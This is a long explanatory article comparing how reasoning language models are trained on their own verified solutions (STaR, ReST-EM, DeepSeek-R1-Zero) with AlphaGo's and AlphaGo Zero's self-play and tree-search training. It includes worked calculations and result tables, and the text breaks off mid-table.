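# Self-training and self-play in reasoning models, compared with how AlphaGo was trained

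## How a model can learn from its own output

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs after some procedure has selected or scored them. In self-play, copies of one model challenge each other, either as opponents in a game or with one setting problems for another to solve. Both methods are now very important in building reasoning models, which are large language models that write out intermediate steps before answering a question in mathematics or programming. Companies build these models in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of human text. Then they give it problems, let it write many solutions, check the solutions automatically, and adjust the network to make it more likely to write solutions like the ones that passed.

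People often compare this second stage with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and with its successor AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman by playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. If the comparison holds, language models may be able to go beyond what people have written down, and perhaps beyond what people can check.

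| Term | Meaning | In Go | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A language model after training on human text and before any further training | A model that has read Go commentary but seldom picks a good move | A model that has read textbooks and answers an equation with a plausible guess |
| Policy | The rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible next move or next word a probability | 30% on a corner point, 1% on a point at the edge | 60% on "factorise" as the next word, 5% on "suppose" |
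| Attempt | One complete game or solution that the policy produces during training | Every move from the empty board to the final count | Every word from the start of a solution to its answer |
| Chain of thought | The intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer | A comparison of two points in words before the choice of one | The lines of algebra before "x = 3" |
| Verifier | Whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded | The rules, which settle who won | A program that compares the answer with a known one |
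| Reward | The number that training tries to raise | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |

Unlike AlphaGo, a language model can write a chain of thought about a Go position. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, LoGos, and rates its play as comparable to that of human professionals. In one example, LoGos surveys the corners, considers R14 because of a local fight, and chooses R8. The base models chose an acceptable move in about 1.5% of test positions, while the smaller version of LoGos did so in 88% after training.

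A reward gives the learner less information than it gets in most machine learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in supervised learning, the learner receives the right answer for each example. In reinforcement learning, it acts and then receives a reward, possibly much later, without being told what it should have done instead.

### The puzzle

Everything in this second stage except the rewards can come from the model itself. The model writes solutions that it could already write, then trains on them. Huang and Block (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why a model that improves itself without external feedback should get better at anything, since it cannot create information that it did not already hold.

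On the standard measures of information, running a fixed procedure over data cannot meaningfully increase the information in it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is because the measures assume a learner with unlimited computing power. They point out how badly the result fits AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind extended to chess and other games. AlphaZero had only the rules and a learning algorithm, both easy to write down, and training produced a large network that played better than any human. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, much as the axioms of arithmetic determine many theorems, but nobody can see that move just by reading the rules. A learner with limited computing power therefore gains something real when it works out such consequences and stores them.

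That removes the air of impossibility. It leaves open where in the training loop the gain comes in, and a short calculation settles that.

### What selection changes

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model produces solution y when it gets problem x. Suppose developers sample many solutions and train on every one of them. For each sampled y, training nudges the network's parameters in the direction that makes y more likely. That direction is the gradient of log p(y|x), written ∇ log p(y|x), and the average nudge is

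Σ p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇ log p = ∇p / p. The last uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. So the updates cancel on average, and the model stays where it was. But each batch of samples misrepresents the distribution slightly, and these errors can add up over many rounds. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats retraining on a model's own samples as a random walk with no preferred direction.

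Now suppose the developers throw away the wrong solutions. Write C for the set of correct ones and p(C) for their total probability, which is just the model's success rate on this problem. The average nudge from the accepted samples is then

Σ [p(y|x) / p(C)] ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(C), with the sum over correct y only.

This is not zero, and it points towards a higher success rate. Davis and Recht (2025) show this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, where they argue that several popular training methods increase some version of p(C).

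Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe the ideal end point of training as p(y|x) restricted to correct y. Wrong solutions get probability zero, and each correct solution gets its old probability divided by p(C), the total probability of all correct solutions. Suppose a model solves an equation correctly by factorising 15% of the time, correctly by the quadratic formula 5% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 80%. In the ideal case, it ends up factorising 75% of the time and using the formula 25%, which keeps the ratio at three to one. Of all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, this one is closest to the base model. However, Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning in practice tends to concentrate on a few correct solutions and neglect the rest.

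*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the result for repeated rounds. In each round, a selector picks one of K candidates, favouring those with higher reward, and the next model trains on the picks. With K = 1, there is no selection, so the distribution doesn't change. With larger K, an output can become at most K times as likely in a single round, and over many rounds the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward.

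These results assume an ideal learner that can match any distribution it is trained on, and the formulas above treat one problem at a time. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem also changes its output on others. Developers rely on this because they usually have the answers to the training problems already and want a model that does better on new ones.

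A model can learn from its own output without a check on correctness if the output is selected in some other way. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained the model on all of them, without checking whether they were correct. One model's first-try success on a set of contest problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The selection took place word by word during sampling, because they changed the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities of the next word, and excluded the least likely words. At many points in a program only one continuation works, and any probability left on the alternatives does harm. At other points several continuations are good. Zhang and colleagues argue that the training removed the unwanted alternatives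 at the first kind of point and kept the variety at the second. When they changed the temperature of the original model without this training, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The result is consistent with the calculation above, since the samples did not come from the model's unaltered distribution.

### How much a verdict is worth

When a verifier checks the model's output, its verdict is the added information. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit on average, and reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. For a success rate p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 0.72 bits when the model passes one time in five, and about 0.01 bits when it passes one time in a thousand.

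This is very little compared with what a model takes in from text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum for ordinary text training at about 16 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) early on, and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of what comes next. A reasoning attempt may run to 10,000 tokens or more before it receives its single verdict. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a training run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines also used such verdicts to train only a small add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers, keeping the 8 billion in the model itself fixed. The add-on learned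 as well as the full network did, as would be expected if the verdicts carry so little information.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that labels itself speculative, gives two reasons why so few bits of feedback can be enough. First, every bit bears on success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text does not. Second, a strong base model needs only a small correction. AlphaZero had no such start, so it had to learn everything from the results of its games and needed a huge number of them. This explanation seems right, though one could add that the one-bit limit applies to the verdict and not to the solution. The model has already written thousands of words of working, and the verdict only has to mark them as worth repeating.

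Davis and Recht note, however, that if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer, no refinement of self-training will help.

### A problem solved one time in five

If a model solves a certain problem 20% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%. Over a thousand problems of this difficulty, the model would solve about 200 with one attempt each and about 830 with eight. The verifier picks out the roughly 1,600 correct solutions among the 8,000 attempts. Without it, the model would train on all 8,000, four-fifths of them wrong, and on average would not improve.

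*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model with almost exactly this success rate. It solved 20.4% of 470 introductory programming problems on the first try. For 41.5% of the problems, at least one of eight attempts was correct, a measure researchers call pass@8. The calculation above would have predicted 84%, which is too high because real problems differ in difficulty. A model that averages one in five solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and extra attempts add little on either kind.

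Zhou and colleagues then had the model write eight solutions to each of 1,500 other problems and built several training sets of 1,300 solutions each to compare. Training on solutions that passed every test raised first-try success on the 470 problems from 20.4% to 25.5%. Training on valid code that failed at least one test left the rate roughly unchanged. By the calculation above, training on failures alone should have lowered it, and it probably held steady because every training set also included the original reference solutions. Solutions that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by about two points. In a further experiment, they varied the share of correct solutions in the training set, and the gain rose in proportion, from 3.6 points when half were correct to 7.4 when all were.

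### Self-training, self-play and learning from a stronger model

In self-training, the problems come from outside and the model supplies the attempts. An early example is STaR, a 2022 method described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The model writes out its reasoning, is trained on the attempts that reach the right answer, and then repeats the process.

In distillation, by contrast, a model learns by imitating a stronger system, which writes the solutions or corrects the learner's. LoGos is mostly an example of this. Ma and colleagues had KataGo, an existing and very strong Go program, annotate ten million positions for the model to study, and later based the rewards on KataGo's ranking of the moves. A model trained this way can become very good, but its progress is not evidence that a system can improve on its own.

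In self-play, the model also provides the challenge. AlphaGo Zero played against itself. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes how one language model typically takes several roles, such as a proposer that writes problems and a solver that works on them, and how both roles learn in more recent versions. The advantage is that the difficulty rises as the model improves. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) credits much of AlphaGo Zero's speed of learning to starting against an opponent as weak as itself that then improved exactly as fast as it did. An evenly matched opponent also keeps the chance of winning near one half, where each result carries the most information. A fixed list of problems doesn't get harder, so as a model improves, more of the problems become too easy to teach it anything.

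Self-training can resemble self-play. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and had it write both problems and answers. The model kept a problem only if it could reach the same answer again from a fresh start and from a paraphrase, and it dropped problems it already solved every time. They call this self-training because no proposer earns a reward for the problems it sets. They also observe that outside supervision was "relocated rather than removed" in the methods leading up to theirs, because the model wrote its own solutions but people still supplied the correct answers or a better teacher.

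Loose comparisons with AlphaGo confuse two programs. According to Plaat, the developers of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first trained it to predict the moves in 160,000 games by strong players, then improved it by self-play. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, used no human games, so it is the better evidence that a machine can do without human examples. A reasoning model starts from an enormous quantity of human writing, so its training begins much more like that of the 2016 program than that of AlphaGo Zero.

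## How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero were trained

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the four components of the 2016 AlphaGo: a policy network that imitates strong human players, a copy of it that improves through self-play, a value network that predicts the winner from any position, and a tree search that uses policy and value networks to choose moves during a game. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, merged the networks into one, and used the search during training as well as during play. The last change matters most for the comparison with reasoning models, because it gave the network a better move to copy in almost every position, whereas the earlier self-play method gave it only the result of the game.

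### The 2016 program

AlphaGo's first policy network was trained on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, each paired with the move a strong amateur had played. Training raised the probability the network assigned to that move. The best version predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier program from another group.

DeepMind then made a copy of this network and improved it with REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. The copy played complete games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Write z for the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every move a that the network played in a position s, training changed its parameters in proportion to

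z ∇ log p(a|s).

Training made every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely. This is the selection calculation from the previous section with a penalty for failures added. It is crude, because most wins include some bad moves and most losses include some good ones. But good moves turn up more often in wins, so the errors average out over many games. DeepMind ran 1.28 million games, in 10,000 batches of 128, in one day on 50 graphics processors.

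The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move and the network did not look ahead.

Silver and colleagues compare this 85% with 11% for supervised learning alone, but the 11% comes from an earlier and smaller network that Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) tested in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlphaGo's own imitation network won 55% of its games against Pachi in DeepMind's internal tournament, where Pachi had 400,000 simulations a move and so was probably stronger than in the 85% test. Self-play therefore raised the win rate from 55% or somewhat more to 85%, a real but moderate gain. On the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger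 player wins, an 80% win rate corresponds to about 240 points, or roughly one amateur rank.

Self-play mattered more for the value network. Trained on the human games, this network memorised them, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so the 30 million positions from 160,000 games provided far fewer independent examples. DeepMind then had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself, more than people could have supplied, and took one position from each. Training on these positions almost eliminated the memorising, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

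The search brought the largest gain. The policy network alone rated 1,517 Elo, while the full program on one machine rated 2,890. The search also did better when guided by the imitation network than by the stronger network from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best move. So in the finished program, self-play improved how positions were judged, but not how the program chose which moves to consider.

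This program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. For the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself, and repeated the procedure several times. DeepMind used the same procedure to train AlphaGo Zero's policy.

### One network, with search inside the training loop

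In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues start AlphaGo Zero from random parameters θ. Its single network takes the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to play, and returns a pair (p, v). The vector p gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass), and v is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move.

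Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a legal move. Each branch stores a prior probability P from the network, a count N of the times the search has followed it, and the average value Q of the positions the search evaluated after that move. Training used 1,600 simulations per move, and each simulation has three steps.

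1. Select. From the root, follow the branch with the highest Q + U, then do the same from the next position, until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated (a leaf). Here U = k P √(ΣN) / (1 + N), where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and k is a constant.
2. Expand and evaluate. Run the network once on the leaf. Its p supplies the priors for the new branches and its v supplies the value of the leaf. If the game has ended there, the rules give the value.
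3. Back up. Return along the path, add one to each N, and update each Q to include the new value. The sign flips at every level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

Q draws the search towards moves that have turned out well, while U draws it towards moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. U shrinks as a move collects visits, so the choice eventually depends mostly on Q. Q is the average of the values found down a branch. If the search has gone down a branch twice and found values of 0.4 and 0.6, Q is 0.5, and a third leaf with a value of −0.2 lowers it to 0.27.

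After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, with π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, so each move's probability is its share of the visits. The program picks its move at random with those probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that, τ is close to 0, so the program plays the most visited move. The 2016 program also chose the most visited move, because one misleading evaluation can give a rarely tried move the highest average value.

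Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules give the result z. For every position s in the game, the program stores s, π and z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where π·log p is the sum of π(a) log p(a) over all moves. The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which discourages memorising.

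The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games. Every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind tested the latest network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used the latest network to generate further self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games.

### A small search by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but C is the best move. For simplicity, every leaf below A has a value of 0.1 for the player choosing the move, every leaf below B has −0.1, and every leaf below C has 0.5. In this example, k is 1, and Q is 0 for a move that the search has not tried.

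All the scores start at 0, and A gets the first visit because it has the highest prior. Before the second simulation, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √1 / (1 + 1) = 0.40, B scores 0.30 and C scores 0.10, so A gets the second visit too.

| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
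| 4 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.17 | A |
| 5 to 8 | 0.40 falling to 0.33 | 0.20 rising to 0.30 | 0.20 rising to 0.26 | A each time |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.28 | B |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.32 | C |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.67 | C |

C's prior is so low that the search first visits it in simulation 11. That visit returns a value of 0.5, and C's score stays above 0.5 from then on. The other two moves' scores stay below 0.5 through simulation 30, so the search chooses C in every simulation from 11 to 30.

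| | Network's p | Visits after 10 | Visits after 30 | Visits after 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 0.1) | 60% | 80% | 27% | 4% |
| B (value −0.1) | 30% | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| C (value 0.5) | 10% | 0% | 67% | 95% |
| Average value of a move drawn with these probabilities | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

If the search stops after 30 simulations, the training target π is 0.27 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.67 for C. With the network's current probabilities, the policy term of the loss is 1.75. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if p matched π exactly, so training raises the probability of C and lowers the other two. If the network also forecast v = 0.1 for this position and the player went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises the forecast as well. The next time a similar position comes up, C starts with a higher prior, and the search can spend its simulations looking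 further ahead along that line.

### Why the loop makes the player stronger

Silver and colleagues describe this loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how good each position is under the current way of playing. Policy improvement uses those estimates to find a better way of playing.

In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement operator as a procedure that takes a policy and returns one that does at least as well from every position and better from at least one. A common way to improve a policy is to shift probability towards moves with higher Q, so that the average Q of the chosen move rises. In the worked example, this average rises from 0.08 to 0.35 after 30 simulations. When the Q values are exact, such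 a shift is guaranteed to improve the policy.

The game results are used to evaluate the improved policy. Both players choose their moves by search, so z is the result of playing on from a position with that policy, and the network learns to predict z.

DeepMind designed the formula for U by hand, so it is less obvious why visit counts should make a good policy. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) show that the share of visits approximately maximises the average Q minus a penalty for moving away from the network's prior. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the policy stays close to the prior in a short search and depends more on the search results in a longer one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that the exact solution to this problem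 makes Q + U equal for every move, and that these scores approach each other over time in an ordinary search. In the example, all three scores are about 0.50 after 1,600 simulations.

The improvement can fail, as it did in the example after ten simulations. The search had not yet tried C, and the visit shares gave an average value of 0.06, worse than the 0.08 of the untrained guess. A network trained on those shares would get weaker. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* identifies this as a flaw in AlphaZero, which can fail to improve when the search leaves some moves at the root unvisited, and proposes a different way of sampling them. DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that any move might be tried.

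The search can also go wrong because the values are wrong. Suppose C's value of 0.5 was a mistake and the move really loses. The search would still favour C, and the network would learn to play it. But the program would then lose games in which it played C, and those results of −1 would lower the forecast until the search stopped favouring C. The loop can correct such errors only because each game is scored independently of the network's forecasts.

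This correction still depends on training with the right games. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo with AI coding tools, says that the improvement is reliable in practice but not guaranteed. For example, he says, a program that always resigns early no longer trains on finished games, so its forecasts for late positions get worse, and the search carries these errors back to earlier moves. He suggests playing about a tenth of the games to the end. DeepMind also did this, to check how often the program resigned games it could have won.

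At the start of training, the network is random and gives the search no useful guidance. It first learns to predict the winner from positions near the end of a game, which are easy to judge because the board is nearly full and the rules soon settle the result. The search then uses these predictions to evaluate positions a few moves earlier, where the policy can start to improve. This process gradually extends to the middle of the game, where Jang thinks the winner is hardest to judge.

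A 200-move game provides 200 training targets for the policy, one from each search, but only one game result for the value network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that this shortage of independent results can slow the training of the value estimates, and therefore the whole self-play loop.

The policy targets are the main advance over REINFORCE, which in 2016 treated every move in a lost game as bad. AlphaGo Zero's network still learns something useful from each position in a lost game, because the search has usually found a better distribution of moves there than the network's own. These targets come from the rules, the network and a great deal of computation, without human knowledge of Go, and are an example of the gain that Finzi and colleagues describe.

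### Two training runs and a network that copied people

In its first training run, which lasted three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds for each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken months to train. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It played on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 across many machines.

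For the second run, DeepMind doubled the depth of the network and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. DeepMind then rated the resulting program in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
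| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The last row matters for comparisons with language models because it shows how strong AlphaGo Zero's network was without search. It was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had searched with 176 graphics processors. Training had thus taught the network to find, in a single pass, moves that would otherwise have taken a great deal of search. But Fan Hui was rated 2,908, so the network alone played at about the level of a professional. It still needed search during the game, which added 2,130 points, to be clearly superhuman.

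AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost by 11 games to 89 to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Starting from human games was evidently not necessary, though we can't conclude from this match alone that it did harm.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves from the KGS games. On a set of professional games, it chose the human move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network from the three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero was beating this human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of those professional games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. Predicting expert moves and playing well are therefore different skills,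 and past some point a network can improve at one without improving at the other. The comparison is imperfect because the KGS collection had only 160,000 games in 2016 and AlphaGo Zero produced about thirty times as many, though the ability to produce more games is one of the advantages of self-play.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that people had not known. It learned ladders, which are long chains of forced captures, only late in training, though they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

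### Chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's training method did not depend on peculiarities of Go, which makes it more informative about learning in general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a version called AlphaZero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game but keeping nearly all the settings the same. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero allows for draws and does not use the symmetry of the Go board. It also updates one network continuously, without waiting for each new version to beat the last.

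| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that used hand-designed rules to evaluate positions. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging position evaluations helps a search that relies on a neural network, because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many leaves. Conventional chess search takes the best or worst value at each level, so the largest errors can reach the root.

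### What still came from outside

AlphaGo Zero did not start from nothing. DeepMind supplied the following:

- The rules, which determine the legal moves and when the game is over.
- A perfect simulator. The search applies the rules to imagined moves, so each position it imagines is exactly the one that would follow, and few tasks outside games offer this. A later program, MuZero, learns its own model of what follows each move and searches inside that.
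- The scoring. Human players usually stop early and agree on who owns which points. DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can score any final position without judgement.
- The network design, which came from image recognition and suits a square grid. DeepMind also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected.
- The settings of the search, which DeepMind tuned automatically, using a network from a preliminary run.

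Training also required a lot of computing power. At 150 moves a game, the three-day run comes to roughly a trillion simulations. Its games would have taken more than nine years if played one after another at 0.4 seconds a move, so over a thousand must have been running at once. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate the games for training AlphaZero. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of about 40 in 2020, and that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

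## How reasoning models are trained on their own solutions

Most reasoning models learn from their own solutions that a verifier has accepted, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from the moves its search found. The reasoning models' training method grew out of a 2017 program that played the board game Hex and used almost the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero. Researchers later kept that loop but replaced the tree search with repeated attempts at each problem, checked against an answer key.

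### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed this loop independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast neural network that learns to imitate it. The search can find a strong move in one position by looking ahead, which the network doesn't do. But as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, the search learns nothing that carries over to other positions, so the method relies on the network for that. Each round has four steps.

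1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program takes positions from them.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it visited each move.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those shares of visits.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search in the next round.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. On a 9-by-9 board, Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move. A search guided by that network won 97% of its games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the same opponent. Later in training, networks playing without search beat the guided searches from earlier rounds.

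The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both used the same number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. The program was still improving when training ended. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation.

In Hex, the expert plays better than the apprentice because it can use the rules to look ahead. Language models had no comparable search, so researchers needed another way to get solutions better than the model's typical one. An answer key was enough, because a model that is sometimes right already writes some solutions better than its average, and researchers can use the key to find them.

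### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a training loop that started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with answers but no worked solutions.

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the model reaches the answer, the program keeps the reasoning and removes the hint.
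4. The original GPT-J, not the latest version, trains on everything kept.
5. The newly trained model starts again at step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

One of the examples for the third step is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning works backwards from that answer, explaining that it must be a place for groceries before checkout and that a cart makes the most sense of the five choices. Without this step, the model learns nothing from a question it fails, and the loop ends when it can't solve any new ones.

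When trained on addition without hints, the model hardly learned to add numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. A version of GPT-3, about 30 times larger than GPT-J, scored 73.0% after training on the answers. On school mathematics, GPT-J's accuracy rose from only 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and ten more rounds with hints added only 0.6 points. By then it was learning from less than 30% of the training problems, because it had found no usable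 reasoning for the rest.

The answer key checks only the answer, so when a guess is correct, the loop trains the model on whatever reasoning came before it. On a question with five choices, a guess is right one time in five. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling as an alternative to hints, the model reached more correct answers through bad reasoning and ended up worse. The loop also cannot start unless the model sometimes succeeds, which the older GPT-2 could not do even at addition. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

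### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints in *Beyond Human Data* because, in early trials, the hints led to many correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, instead relied on more attempts by Google's PaLM 2 models.

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming problems.
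2. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program against its tests.
3. The developers keep at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training set.
4. The base model trains on these solutions, and the result writes the solutions for the next round.

EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step reweights the model's solutions towards the correct ones, and the second fits the model to the reweighted solutions. This is the selection calculation from the first section, done in large rounds.

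In mathematics, the method raised accuracy on new problems by 6.3 points for the larger model and 5.9 for a smaller one, and the gains in programming were similar. But the gains levelled off quickly. The larger model reached 41% on the mathematics test after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%, so repeating the process helped a little. In programming, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

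The model also learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, possibly because its own were closer to what it would have written anyway. Singh and colleagues tested this by training one copy of the model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 problems and another copy on a model-written solution to each.

Expert iteration had not levelled off in Hex, probably because each round of games supplied new positions, and the search could find better moves in them than the network would have played. ReST-EM, by contrast, reused the same few thousand problems each round and could only select from solutions the model had already written.

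### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The next step was to update the model continuously and to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes the best-documented example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the report in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

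R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples, only an instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer. The reasoning problems that Guo and colleagues list for reinforcement learning have these sources and checks:

| Subject | Problems | How the verifier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final number or expression with the known answer |
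| Programming | 17,000 contest problems, plus 8,000 bugs to fix | Runs the program against tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Checks which of four to eight options the model chose |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares the answer with the known one |

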